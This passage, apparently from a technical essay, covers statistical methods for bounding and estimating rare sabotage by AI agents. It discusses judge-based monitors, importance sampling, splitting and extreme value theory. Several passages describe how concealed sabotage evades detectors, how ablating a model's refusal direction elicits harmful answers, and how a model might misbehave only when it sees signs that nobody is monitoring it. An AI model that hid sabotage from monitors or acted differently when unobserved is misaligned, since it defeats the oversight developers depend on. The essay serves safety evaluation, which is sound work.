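None of these comes close to supporting a claim of one per million. Eight flags are also evidence that the model commits sabotage, since false alarms alone would produce eight or more only 1.2% of the time. Cowan and Lista warn against calling this a discovery just because the interval excludes zero. Particle physicists usually claim a discovery only when the probability that background alone would produce such a large excess is about one in 3.5 million or less, and a developer who runs dozens of tests should expect a few excesses like this one by chance. Still, a 1.2% probability is low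 enough to justify investigating the model.

### The method colliders use

Most collider experiments set limits in another way, called CLs. For a simple count, it divides the probability of seeing so few events with the signal present by the probability of seeing so few with background alone:

$$\mathrm{CL}_s=\frac{\mathrm{CL}_{s+b}}{\mathrm{CL}_b}=\frac{P(\text{at most } n\mid\mu+b)}{P(\text{at most } n\mid b)}$$

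The analyst excludes $\mu$ at 90% confidence if this ratio is 0.10 or less. For zero flags, the ratio reduces to $e^{-(\mu+b)}/e^{-b}=e^{-\mu}$. The background cancels, so the limit on $\mu$ is 2.30, or 38 acts per million tasks, however many false alarms the developer expected. The CLs limit is 73 per million for three flags and 167 per million for eight.

Read's *Presentation of Search Results* traces the method to the search for the Higgs boson at LEP, a collider at CERN. Nobody knew the particle's mass, so physicists tested one possible mass after another. LEP would have produced fewer Higgs bosons if they were heavier, and above some mass the expected signal was negligible. An ordinary test at 95% confidence would still exclude such a mass 5% of the time, because the background happened to be low. Over a wide range of masses, physicists would be bound to rule out some that their detector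 could not test. Dividing by $\mathrm{CL}_b$ prevents this, because the ratio stays near 1 when the predictions with and without a signal are nearly the same.

CLs limits are too cautious, however. They cover the true value more often than the stated confidence level, by an amount that depends on the true value. *Frequentist limit setting in effective field theories* (2015) describes this overcoverage as a consequence of the method's design. Experimenters accepted this drawback, and the method passed from LEP to the Large Hadron Collider. *Experimental Status of Supersymmetry after the LHC Run-I* (2016) describes it as part of the standard procedure of the collider's two largest experiments. Adye (2026) tells graduate students that CLs limits are "not really used outside our field".

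Cowan (2025), in *CLs, Power-Constrained Limits, etc*, argues for an alternative with less hidden caution. A physicist using it calculates an ordinary limit but never publishes one below the smallest signal that the experiment had a reasonable chance of excluding. Cowan now recommends setting that chance at 50%. At that setting, a quiet result in the developer's test could never give a limit below 61 per million. An earlier version set the chance at 16%, and physicists at the Tevatron, an American collider, considered it for their own Higgs search. According to *Combined CDF and D0 Upper Limits on Standard Model Higgs Boson Production* (2011), it would have made the range of masses they expected to exclude about 40% wider. They kept CLs and Bayesian limits, partly because the alternative would wrongly exclude a real signal more often and depended on an arbitrary threshold.

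### Whether a noisier judge should get a tighter limit

For zero flags, three respectable methods give the developer limits of 18, 38 and 61 per million. The lowest, from Feldman and Cousins, is awkward because the same method would have given a looser limit, 24 per million, if the developer had used a perfect judge that caught all sabotage and raised no false alarms.

Zech's *Confronting classical and Bayesian confidence limits to examples* objects to this with a story about a garden of apple and pear trees. Before sunrise, the owner sees no fruit on the ground, though it is too dark to tell apples from pears. He concludes with 90% confidence that fewer than 2.3 apples fall on an average night. His wife, a classical statistician, says he must subtract the pears he expected. He answers that there aren't any pears. When the sun rises and apples can be told from pears, the classical limit changes,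 even though there is still no fruit on the ground.

The developer can get the same effect by hiring somebody to review the flags. If the reviewer recognizes every false alarm, the background falls from 3 to 0, and the Feldman–Cousins limit for zero flags rises from 18 to 41 per million, even though there are no flags to review.

Feldman and Cousins anticipated such complaints and attributed them to a "misplaced Bayesian interpretation of classical intervals". Their interval describes how a procedure performs over many experiments, and that definition doesn't require a better experiment to get a tighter limit every time. Zech replied that one needn't be a Bayesian to think that two measurements with the same information should give the same result.

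A Bayesian limit avoids the problem. When there are no flags, the likelihood is $e^{-\mu}e^{-b}$, and the second factor drops out because it is the same for every $\mu$. The limit therefore doesn't depend on the background, as long as the prior doesn't. With a uniform prior the limit is 2.30, the same as the CLs limit, and Cowan and Lista note that the two methods agree for any Poisson count. They agree because Read developed CLs as a generalization of a formula by Zech that already matched the Bayesian result. The uniform prior is still arbitrary, but the agreement gives the CLs limit both a frequentist and a Bayesian justification.

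The dispute had practical consequences for KARMEN 2, an experiment in England that looked for one type of neutrino turning into another. An American experiment, LSND, had reported evidence of this. KARMEN 2's early data contained no events, although its physicists expected 2.88 from background. *Statistical interpretations of the null result of the KARMEN 2 experiment*, by Giunti, compares the possible limits on the signal. The Bayesian limit of 2.3 events did not rule out a large part of LSND's result, while the Feldman–Cousins limit of 1.1 contradicted nearly all of it. The KARMEN physicists warned in *The Search for Neutrino Oscillations numubar->nuebar with KARMEN* that their limit might become weaker as they collected more data. *Upper limits for neutrino oscillations muon-antineutrino to electron-antineutrino from muon decay*, by Armbruster, Blair and colleagues, reports 15 events in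 the full data, against an expected background of 15.8, so the early absence of events had been a lucky fluctuation. The larger data set still disagreed with much of what LSND had claimed.

Feldman and Cousins recommend that an experiment with fewer events than its expected background publish its sensitivity next to its limit. The sensitivity is the average limit that many such experiments would obtain if there were no signal. For a background of 3 events it is 4.42 events, or 74 per million, which the developer would report next to the limit of 18 per million. If a reviewer removed the false alarms, the sensitivity would improve to 41 per million. The sensitivities correctly rank the setup without false alarms as better, whereas the limits for zero flags rank it as worse. Cowan and Lista prefer the median to the mean, and suggest also showing how widely the limits would scatter. A limit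 far below the expected one may mean that the analyst has overestimated the background.

Giunti points out that the expected sensitivity can't replace the limit, because it ignores what the experiment observed. But a developer could measure it before the test and so commit to a figure that a lucky result can't improve.

For a claim about the safety of one model, CLs is the better choice when the count is low. When there are no flags, expecting more false alarms doesn't lower the CLs limit, and the method errs on the side of caution. When the count is well above the background, the Feldman–Cousins interval is more informative, and Read himself recommends it for measuring a signal already known to exist. Choosing between the two based on the count would be a new kind of flip-flopping, so the developer should publish both every time, along with the count, the expected background and the efficiency,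 so readers can calculate any other limit they prefer.

### When the error rates are uncertain

So far the developer has known the judge's error rates exactly. In practice it has to measure them, and the measurements are uncertain. Suppose it runs the judge on 300,000 outputs it knows are harmless and gets nine false alarms. It should then expect three false alarms, give or take one, in a test of 100,000 tasks.

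One way to allow for this is to average over the possible backgrounds, weighting each by its plausibility $f(b)$:

$$P(n\mid\mu)=\int P(n\mid\mu,b)\,f(b)\,db$$

Giunti did this for KARMEN 2, and physicists associate the approach with Cousins and Highland, who used it for uncertain efficiencies. The approach is a hybrid because it treats the background as a matter of belief and the signal rate as a fixed unknown. If $f(b)$ is a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, the CLs limit for three flags rises from 73 to 78 per million. The limit for zero flags stays the same, because the averaged background factor cancels just as the fixed one did. The chance that false alarms alone would produce at least eight flags changes more, from 1.2% to 2.6%.

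The same averaging works for recall. If the developer estimated the 60% recall from only 17 known cases of sabotage, the estimate has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, which raises the limit for zero flags only slightly, from 38 to 40 per million.

The other common approach is the profile likelihood. The analyst writes one likelihood for all the data, including the tests of the judge, and asks how well each sabotage rate can fit if the judge's error rates take whatever values suit it best:

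$$\lambda(p)=\frac{\max_{\varepsilon,b}L(p,\varepsilon,b)}{\max_{p,\varepsilon,b}L(p,\varepsilon,b)}$$

In large samples, the 90% interval contains every $p$ for which $-2\ln\lambda(p)$ is at most 2.71. Cowan and Lista caution that with small counts the real coverage may be higher or lower than 90%, so the analyst should check it by simulating many experiments. This caution applies to the developer, whose counts are 0, 3 and 8.

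Extra uncertainty should weaken a limit, but Read notes that in a purely frequentist analysis, more uncertainty about the background can strengthen it. With CLs, that uncertainty always weakens the limit, which is another reason to prefer CLs when the party doing the analysis would benefit from a low limit.

### Correcting for a language-model judge

AI developers increasingly use language models as judges, and many simply report the share of outputs that the judge flagged. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests. If $f$ is the judge's false-alarm rate on harmless outputs and $\varepsilon$ its recall, the corrected rate is

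$$\hat p=\frac{n/N-f}{\varepsilon-f}$$

With eight flags, the developer's uncorrected figure is 80 per million. Subtracting 30 per million for false alarms and dividing by 0.6 to account for missed cases gives about 83 per million. The two errors nearly cancel here by coincidence. With three flags, the uncorrected figure is 30 per million and the corrected estimate is zero.

Lee and colleagues also calculate a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in both error rates. They simulated a judge that correctly identified 90% of positive cases and 70% of negative ones, using 1,000 test items and 200 items with human labels. Over 10,000 repetitions, their 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Intervals based on the uncorrected share almost never did, except at a few values of the true rate. On human votes about which of two chatbot answers was better, with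 GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the corrected intervals contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time.

These tests covered common outcomes. The lowest nonzero rate in the simulation was 5%. When the behavior is very rare, false alarms cause three further difficulties.

False alarms can hide the signal. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs would be respectable in most evaluations, but it would raise about 1,000 false alarms in the developer's test. Random variation alone would change that number by about 32 from one test to the next, while a sabotage rate of 83 per million tasks would add only five flags. If the developer's measurement of the 1% rate has a relative error of 10%, the expected number of false alarms is uncertain by 100, as many flags as a sabotage rate of about 1,700 per million tasks would add.

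The interval also becomes unreliable when flags are rare. To make it work better in small samples, Lee and colleagues add one imaginary error and one imaginary correct answer to each measurement of the judge. If the judge made no mistakes on 1,000 harmless outputs, this adjustment implies a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, or 100 false alarms in 100,000 tasks. That matters little when the true rate is 30%, but it is far too many when the developer has only three flags. CLs or Feldman–Cousins limits are more suitable for counts this small.

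Finally, the judge may not save any human work. Lee and colleagues compare using human labels to measure the judge's errors with using the same number of labels to estimate the rate directly, without a judge. Their condition for when the judge helps implies that, if it is equally accurate on positive and negative cases, it is worth using for rare behavior only when its error rate is below the rate being measured. For a rate of one per million, it would have to be wrong less than once in a million outputs. Even on the chatbot votes, where neither outcome was rare, none of the seven judges they examined did better than human labels alone.

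The developer has an advantage over physicists, though, because a person can often read a flagged transcript and tell whether the model committed sabotage. Physicists can't examine a flash of light in a water tank and learn for certain whether a proton decayed. Reading eight transcripts also takes far less work than labeling 300,000 harmless ones. If five of the eight are real, the background is close to zero and the 90% Feldman–Cousins interval runs from 31 to 167 per million. If none is real, the CLs limit is 38 per million, the same as for zero flags. With this review, the judge serves as a filter, and its false alarms only take up the reviewer's time, as long as the reviewer makes few mistakes.

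### Known cases may be too easy

Reviewing the flagged outputs doesn't uncover sabotage that the judge missed. To account for those misses, the developer has to rely on the judge's recall, measured on known positives, which are outputs the developer already knows to be sabotage.

Because sabotage is rare, the collection has to contain a much larger share of it than ordinary use does, or there would be hardly any cases to test the judge on. Lee and colleagues show that several other correction methods, including the popular prediction-powered inference, give biased results when the two shares differ. Their own method avoids this bias and requires only that the judge catch the same proportion of positives in the collection as in the real test.

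The judge's recall may well be lower on undiscovered cases than on known ones. Staff may have written the known cases or instructed a model to commit sabotage, and such cases are likely to be more blatant than those of a model trying not to get caught. Other known cases may come from past incidents, but only from those that somebody noticed. If the judge flagged those incidents in the first place, its recall on them is 100% by construction.

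Suppose the judge catches 60% of the known cases but only 20% of real ones. The CLs limit for zero flags should then be 115 per million instead of 38. Having only 17 known cases changed the limit by much less, about 5%. Collecting 1,000 more of the same kind would nearly eliminate that 5% but would not reduce the threefold error, which is therefore a systematic uncertainty.

Super-Kamiokande's physicists faced a milder version of the problem because they could base their simulated proton decays on well-tested physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of what undiscovered sabotage looks like. Some physicists secretly plant artificial events in their own data. Doing the same in an AI test would check whether the whole team finds the planted cases, but those could also be easier to find than real ones.

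Reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts would avoid the bias, but at these rates it would take too long. At 83 acts per million tasks and 60% recall, the detector misses about 33 per million. Reading 1,000 unflagged transcripts would give a 3% chance of finding a missed act, and a 95% chance would require reading about 90,000.

Adding a second judge that works differently, such as one that checks the computer's logs instead of the model's written answers, is an easier way to get evidence. Any confirmed sabotage that only the second judge finds is a real case from the test itself, and probably harder to detect than the staged examples. Both judges could still miss the same subtle acts. The developer can also group the known cases by how well the model concealed its actions and measure recall for each group. Lee and colleagues suggest something similar for features such as the length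 or style of an answer. If recall is 90% for crude sabotage and 20% for well-hidden sabotage, zero flags in 100,000 tasks gives a limit of 26 per million for the crude kind and 115 per million for the hidden kind.

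## Can sampling be steered toward rare failures without distorting their rate?

The limits so far show how bad the developer's model could be. Estimating how bad it actually is takes far more tasks. With $n$ tasks, the standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ is, for small rates, a relative error of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

To bring the relative error down to 10%, the developer has to see about 100 acts of sabotage, which takes $100/p$ tasks. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, which takes ten million runs to measure. At one act per million tasks, the developer would need 100 million tasks, which is a thousand times as many as it actually tested and equal to ten days of customer traffic. Almost all of those tasks would go well, and the developer would learn very little about sabotage from them.

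Importance sampling and splitting make failures common in the test, then correct for this when estimating their rate. Both can save a great deal of work, but they can also miss a whole kind of failure without any sign of it in the data.

### Importance sampling

Let $P(x)$ be the probability that the model produces output $x$, and let $h(x)$ be 1 if that output is sabotage and 0 if it isn't. The developer picks a second distribution $Q$, called the proposal, in which sabotage is common. Multiplying and dividing by $Q(x)$ leaves the rate unchanged:

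$$p=\sum_x P(x)\,h(x)=\sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,h(x)$$

The right-hand side is an average over outputs drawn from $Q$. The developer can therefore draw $N$ outputs from the proposal and count each act of sabotage with a weight of $w=P/Q$:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}w(x_i)\,h(x_i)$$

If the proposal makes some output a million times more likely, that output counts for a millionth. The estimate is right on average as long as the proposal can produce every harmful output that the real model can. Its precision depends on the weights:

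$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_x\frac{P(x)^2}{Q(x)}\,h(x)-p^2\right]$$

The ideal proposal would produce nothing but sabotage, with every variety in its natural proportion. All the weights would then equal $p$, and a single sample would give the exact answer. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing $p$, but it is a useful standard of comparison. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, use it to split the variance into two parts. If $r$ is the share of the proposal's outputs that are sabotage, then

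$$\left(\frac{\text{standard error}}{p}\right)^2=\frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{D}{r}\right]$$

Here $D$ measures how far the proposal's mix of failures departs from the natural mix, and it is zero when the two match. If they match perfectly and half the samples contain sabotage, the developer needs 100 samples for a relative error of 10%, compared with 100 million under plain sampling.

### A low estimate with a small error bar

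The developer can observe $r$ but not $D$. Suppose the model deletes files in 0.4 per million tasks and alters invoices in 0.6 per million, for a true rate of one act per million. The developer builds a proposal from examples of deleted files. Under this proposal, the model deletes files in half of its tasks but alters invoices in only one per million.

A test of 1,000 tasks then gives about 500 deletions. If they all have the same weight, the estimate is 0.40 acts per million, less than half the true rate of one per million, with an apparent standard error of only 0.013. In 999 out of 1,000 such tests, no invoice is altered. In the remaining one, a single altered invoice has a weight of 0.6 and raises the estimate to about 600 per million. The method is unbiased because the average over all tests equals the true rate, but the real standard error is about 19 per million, 1,500 times the apparent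 one.

Inspecting the weights more carefully wouldn't help, because the large ones belong to outputs that never appeared. Yang and colleagues write that the observed weights "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths". In their small simulated example, most batches of samples missed the neglected failures and so severely underestimated $D$.

Defensive sampling, a common safeguard, draws some share of the tasks from the original model. If that share is 10%, no weight can exceed 10, so an unexpected failure distorts the estimate less. But then only about 100 of the 1,000 tasks come from the original model. If none of them shows a kind of sabotage that the proposal missed, the rule of three rules out only rates above 3% for it. The developer could also combine several proposals, each built around a different kind of sabotage, though this covers only the kinds someone has thought of.

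High estimates are more trustworthy than low ones. An estimate that is never negative and is correct on average has at most a 5% chance of exceeding twenty times the true rate. One-twentieth of the estimate is therefore a 95% lower limit on the rate, even if the proposal distribution is poor. There is no corresponding upper limit, which the developer would need to claim that the model is safe.

### Unsafe copies of the tested model

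In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first measured how much harmful behavior a test can miss when it checks only one answer per request. They gave five safety-trained models the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, without jailbreaks, and had another model judge the answers. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 of its answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

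The second figure, 74%, is the share of queries with at least one answer flagged as harmful, not the rate of harmful answers. A query with a 1 in 10,000 chance of eliciting a harmful answer on each try has a 63% chance of producing at least one in 10,000 tries, so many of these queries could be very safe on any single try. The judge's false alarms also accumulate. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of the queries even if the model never gave a harmful answer. False alarms probably aren't the main explanation here, since the same judge flagged answers to only 17.9% of the queries for another model, Olmo-3-7B.

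To estimate the small probabilities more cheaply, Angell and colleagues turned the tested model into its own proposal. They compared its internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, took the difference as a "refusal direction" and partly removed it while the model was writing. This made harmful answers much more common. Both versions of the model assign a probability to every token, so the weight of an answer is a product of ratios:

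$$w(x)=\prod_{t}\frac{P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}{Q(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}$$

Two adjustments keep the weights under control. At each step, the proposal mixes in some of the original model's token probabilities. After a set number of tokens, sampling switches entirely to the original model, so all later ratios equal 1. Angell and colleagues chose the steering strength, the mixing proportion and the switching point using a tenth of the queries, then applied the same settings to all of them.

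The resulting estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method had a similar advantage in measuring flattery and made-up facts in answers to harmless questions, and the advantage was larger where the behavior was rarer.

Angell and colleagues' comparison can't show much about rarer behavior. Their reference was plain sampling with 10,000 answers. If the probability of a harmful answer is 1 in 10,000, such a sample contains one on average, so the relative error is about 100%. They also left out queries for which the reference sample contained no harmful answers. Some of their published estimates are far lower than 1 in 10,000, including one of 5 in a trillion for the model Phi-4. When they had another model reword that query 25 times without trying to make it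 more effective, the estimate for the worst version was 1.5 in 1,000. The model may be that sensitive to wording, or the first estimate may have missed a kind of harmful answer. Plain sampling can confirm the high estimate, and they ran such a check for some of the highest-risk rewordings, but 5 in a trillion is too low to confirm that way.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), who propose a competing method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, tested this one on a model that writes short stories. Its estimate of how often the model wrote a story above a high toxicity score was within about 3% of the right answer. When they lowered the threshold and reused the same samples, the estimate was 58% too low, because the proposal had been specialized for the most toxic stories and produced too few of the milder ones. A developer whose proposal imitates known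 kinds of sabotage could likewise underestimate the rate of sabotage if the model also engages in other kinds.

Yang and colleagues studied much lower probabilities by choosing events whose rates they could establish independently, such as the appearance of particular tokens in a small model's output. They retrained the model's weights to make the event common, then used the retrained model as the proposal. For events with probabilities between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-9}$, this was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting the training. The precision was modest, but still useful to somebody who doesn't know whether a rate is one in a million or one in a billion. With 128 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16.

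Agent tasks would be harder than any of these tests because they are long and the ratios for each token multiply. If the logarithm of each token's ratio varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, the uneven weights would waste about a fifth of the samples for a 100-token answer. For a 10,000-token task, 70 billion samples would be worth about as much as one. Handing over to the original model early avoids this problem, but it works only if a few steered tokens are enough to start the sabotage.

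### Steering the questions instead of the answers

Kim and colleagues apply importance sampling to the inputs. They took grade-school math problems and turned the names and numbers into blanks, which gave about 100,000 equally likely variants of each problem. They then ran batches of variants, noted which values the failures had in common and made those values more likely in the next batch. They weight each variant by its original probability divided by its new one. The method doesn't require the model's output probabilities, so it works on any model that answers questions.

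The method needs fewer runs when failures cluster, as they often did here. For one problem, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, involved the fraction 2/7. For another, 81% of the failures of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite involved the number 35, and the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong. On that problem, the method needed 156 times fewer runs than plain sampling for the same precision. On the other problems, the reduction ranged from none to about seventeenfold.

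The record figure also depended on voting. Kim and colleagues counted a failure only when a majority vote over several answers was wrong, which filters out random slips and leaves the systematic errors. The saving was 156-fold with votes over 16 answers, but 6% with votes over 4 answers to the same problem. An agent sabotages a task once, with no vote to cancel chance, and Kim and colleagues warn that the method may work less well in that case.

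Most of the failure rates estimated in the paper were between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, which is 10 to 100 times the rate allowed by the "five nines" (99.999% reliability) in its title. The search also has to find some failures before it can be steered toward more. When a model made no errors on a problem in a million runs, the paper could report only an ordinary upper limit on the failure rate, 5.3 per million at 99% confidence.

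The developer could use this approach if it suspected sabotage clustered in certain tasks, such as tasks where the agent comes across a password. The developer would need a task generator with a known probability for every kind of task.

### Splitting

Splitting avoids the weights by writing a tiny probability as a product of larger ones. Suppose the judge gives every task a severity score, and let $F_1, F_2, \dots, F_6$ be the events that the score passes six increasingly high thresholds, the last of which defines sabotage. Since no task can pass a threshold without passing all the lower ones,

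$$p=P(F_1)\,P(F_2\mid F_1)\cdots P(F_6\mid F_5)$$

If each of the six factors is 0.1, their product is one in a million. The developer starts with 1,000 random tasks and keeps the 100 with the highest scores. The lowest of those 100 scores becomes the first threshold. The developer then makes small random changes to the 100 tasks and runs the new versions. If a new version scores below the threshold, the developer rejects it and counts the old version again. After 900 runs, there is a new population of 1,000 tasks at or above the first threshold. The developer keeps the top 100 of these, uses their lowest score as the next threshold, and repeats the process. Six stages take $1{,}000+5\times900=5{,}500$ runs.

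Each stage estimates its factor with a relative error of about 9.5%, so the product has an error of about 23% if the samples are independent. Plain sampling would need about 18 million tasks to match that. The samples aren't fully independent, because the changed tasks resemble the ones they came from, so the real error is larger than 23%. Even if it were much larger, plain sampling would need far more tasks to match it.

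Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this method on 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they could reach only by sending prompts and reading the answers. The behaviors were answers of extreme length and, for the open models, endless repetition. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, a tenth of the prompts led to answers of at least 878 tokens. The next two thresholds, each passed by a tenth of the remaining population, were 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. About a third of the last population reached the target of 20,000 tokens, which gives

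$$0.1\times0.1\times0.1\times0.335\approx3.4\times10^{-4}$$

This took 3,700 runs, in which plain sampling would have found about one such answer. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3%.

These rates do not describe ordinary use. To make small changes to a prompt possible, Eshra and colleagues generated each prompt from 200 random numbers, which they converted into 40 tokens using a second model's vocabulary. The tokens need not form a sensible request. One model, Phi-4-reasoning, ran past 20,000 tokens on every prompt, which it is very unlikely to do on normal questions. Changing the second model also changes the prompts, and for one of Nvidia's Nemotron models this moved the estimated rate of overlong answers from 54.5% to 0.93%. Eshra and colleagues therefore call their figures "controlled reference measures, not … estimates of deployment prevalence". The figures are suitable for comparing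 models on the same prompts. In the four cases where the researchers also ran plain sampling, the average results agreed, but they have not validated the method for much rarer events.

### Borrowing from physics and chemistry

Physicists and chemists have long faced this problem in simulations of molecules, where the interesting events, such as a protein folding, may take far longer than anyone can afford to simulate. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, physicists at the University of Nottingham, adapted three of their methods to text. The first is transition path sampling. It takes a finished text, cuts it at a random point, has the model write a new ending and then accepts or rejects the result by a rule that favors extreme scores. After many rounds, the texts follow a tilted version of the model's own distribution:

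$$P_\lambda(x)=\frac{e^{-\lambda\phi(x)}\,P(x)}{Z(\lambda)}$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the score of the text, $\lambda$ sets the strength and direction of the tilt, and $Z(\lambda)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The weight needed to undo the tilt is $P/P_\lambda=Z(\lambda)\,e^{\lambda\phi(x)}$. The model's own probability of the text cancels out, so the analyst needs only the score and $Z(\lambda)$. The other two methods provide $Z(\lambda)$. Umbrella sampling runs the simulation at several tilt strengths, so that neighboring runs overlap. The multistate Bennett acceptance ratio, a technique from free-energy calculations, then combines the runs into one distribution.

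Dorman and colleagues tried this on a small model that writes children's stories, to estimate how often it would write something very hard to read. They scored the texts with a standard formula for reading age. Each method used a similar number of tokens, more than 400 million, but the tilted runs measured probabilities orders of magnitude lower than plain sampling could. Many of the most extreme texts were a single syllable repeated dozens of times. The model assigned these texts fairly high probability, even though nothing like them appears in children's stories.

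They also checked their errors more thoroughly than most. They discarded the start of each run and any runs that had not settled, then tested the effect of doubling the run length. For the rarest scores, some estimates changed by nearly their whole value, so they trust those only to an order of magnitude. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on events with known probabilities below about 1 in 100,000, it found none. A search that rewrites one text bit by bit can get stuck far from an isolated group of failures.

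### What a tester has to know

The methods make quite different demands.

| Method | Output probabilities | Severity score | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Needed, along with the ability to modify the model | Yes or no is enough, but tuning requires some harmful answers | One fixed query at a time |
| Kim and colleagues | Not needed | Yes or no is enough, but the search has to find some failures | A known probability for every input |
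| Eshra and colleagues | Not needed | Has to be graded | A defined distribution that allows small changes |
| Dorman and colleagues | Not needed | Has to be graded, preferably smooth | One fixed prompt, and the ability to restart the model partway through a text |

The developer can use any of these methods. An outside evaluator who can only send prompts can use the second and third, and also the fourth if the interface lets the model continue a half-finished text.

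The last column matters most for estimating a rate in real use. If sabotage occurs once per million tasks because every task carries a one-in-a-million risk, steering the model's answers on a few hundred typical tasks would measure the rate well. But the rate would be the same if one task in a million always provoked sabotage and the others never did. A few hundred typical tasks would almost certainly not include that one, and steering the answers on the others would not reveal it. Methods that steer inputs can find such tasks, but only within a distribution that someone has written down, and neither math problems with blanks nor strings of 40 tokens resemble what customers ask an agent to do.

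### Catastrophes with no milder stages

Length is an ideal score for splitting because an answer can't reach 20,000 tokens without first reaching 1,000. Sabotage may have no intermediate stages to score. If every task scores zero until the agent wipes a database, the 100 "most severe" of the first 1,000 tasks are no different from the rest, and splitting is no better than plain sampling.

In theory, a perfect score always exists. It is the probability that the task will end in sabotage given everything the agent has done so far. Yang and colleagues point out that this probability is $p$ before the agent has done anything, so calculating the score means solving the original problem.

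Steering by an imperfect score can take more samples than plain sampling. Liu and colleagues use a kind of splitting that Huber and Kim invented in 1996 to simulate how proteins bind. It starts many answers at once, stops them at intervals, copies the promising ones and drops some of the rest. It divides an answer's weight among its copies, so the estimate stays unbiased however the promising answers are chosen, but its precision depends on that choice. For a toxic story with a probability of about 1 in 80,000, scoring unfinished stories by their toxicity so far took 2.6 times as many samples as plain sampling, because a story's opening is a poor guide to its ending. The best version scored stories by the model's internal activity early on and by toxicity later, and took about half as many samples as plain sampling.

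For an agent, the developer can look for steps that sabotage requires. For example, an agent might need administrator access to wipe a database. If it obtains access in one task per thousand, and wipes the database in one out of a thousand of those cases, about 100,000 tasks would measure the first probability to within 10%. Another 100,000 runs, restarted from the moments when the agent had just gained access, would measure the second about as precisely. Measuring the overall rate of one in a million directly, with similar precision, would take about 100 million runs instead of 200,000.

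The required step may be harmless and far more common than sabotage, but all sabotage must go through it. Yang and colleagues make the same point about the signals they use to train a proposal. A signal that also picks out harmless behavior wastes samples, but one that misses some harmful behavior can make the estimate too low. If half of the sabotage needs no administrator access, the calculation above leaves out that half, and nothing in the result shows the error. Splitting on a severity score can go wrong in the same way. When some sabotage grows out of milder misconduct and some comes without warning, the population fills up with tasks that produce the first kind, and small changes to those tasks may never produce the second.

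The hardest case is a model that behaves perfectly until it sees a particular cue, such as a sign that nobody is monitoring it. If the developer guesses the cue, the problem becomes easy. Say the cue appears in one real task out of 100,000 and the model then commits sabotage 10% of the time. A test of 1,000 tasks that all contain the cue would show about 100 acts of sabotage, enough to measure the sabotage rate given the cue to within 10% of its value, and usage records would show how often the cue appears. If the developer doesn't guess the cue, the search is likely to find nothing and return an estimate of zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that searches over inputs often return zero for the rarest events, even when the true probability is known to be positive. Such a zero doesn't lower the upper limit of 30 acts per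 million set by the developer's 100,000 clean tasks.

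## Can a failure rate be predicted before any failure is seen?

Importance sampling and splitting both start from observed failures, or from milder misconduct that can escalate into them. A developer whose tests have produced neither can try to extrapolate. The developer measures a quantity that varies between tasks even when nothing goes wrong, such as the model's probability of committing sabotage, and extends the trend to tasks too rare to appear in the test. This works only if the unseen failures continue a pattern visible in the tests, and every method below depends on some version of that assumption.

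### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Engineers use it to decide how high to build a sea wall, which may have to hold back a flood worse than any on record. Its central result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, is that the largest of many independent values, suitably rescaled, tends toward one of only three types of distribution, if it converges at all. This resembles the better-known central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent measurements tend toward a normal distribution.

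The type depends on the tail, the part of the distribution that covers rare, high values. Values with a hard ceiling give the reverse Weibull type. Heavy tails, such as those of personal fortunes, give the Fréchet type. In these, doubling the value divides its frequency by about the same factor each time. Between the two lies the Gumbel type. Its simplest case is the exponential tail, where adding a fixed amount to the value divides the frequency by the same factor each time. If $S(x)$ is the share of values above $x$, an exponential tail satisfies

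$$\log S(x)=ax+b$$

with a negative $a$. This is a straight line, so a forecaster can fit it to the highest values on record and read off how high the values should go in a sample a thousand times larger.

### Forecasting the worst query

Anthropic's researchers apply this idea to the elicitation probability of each query, its chance of producing the behavior on a single try. They convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score:

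$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)$$

With natural logarithms, the score is −2.63 for a probability of one in a million, −1.53 for 1%, 0.37 for 50% and 2.25 for 90%. The double logarithm comes partly from an analogy with AI training, where the logarithm of a model's average prediction error falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used to train it. Searching more queries for the worst one is also a kind of optimization, so the worst query's score might rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries.

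The method fits a straight line, $\log S(\psi)=a\psi+b$, to the ten highest scores in the test, taking $S$ to be $i/m$ for the $i$-th highest of $m$ scores. The score $Q(n)$ that one query in $n$ exceeds then satisfies $\log(1/n)=aQ(n)+b$, so

$$Q(n)=-\frac{\log n+b}{a}$$

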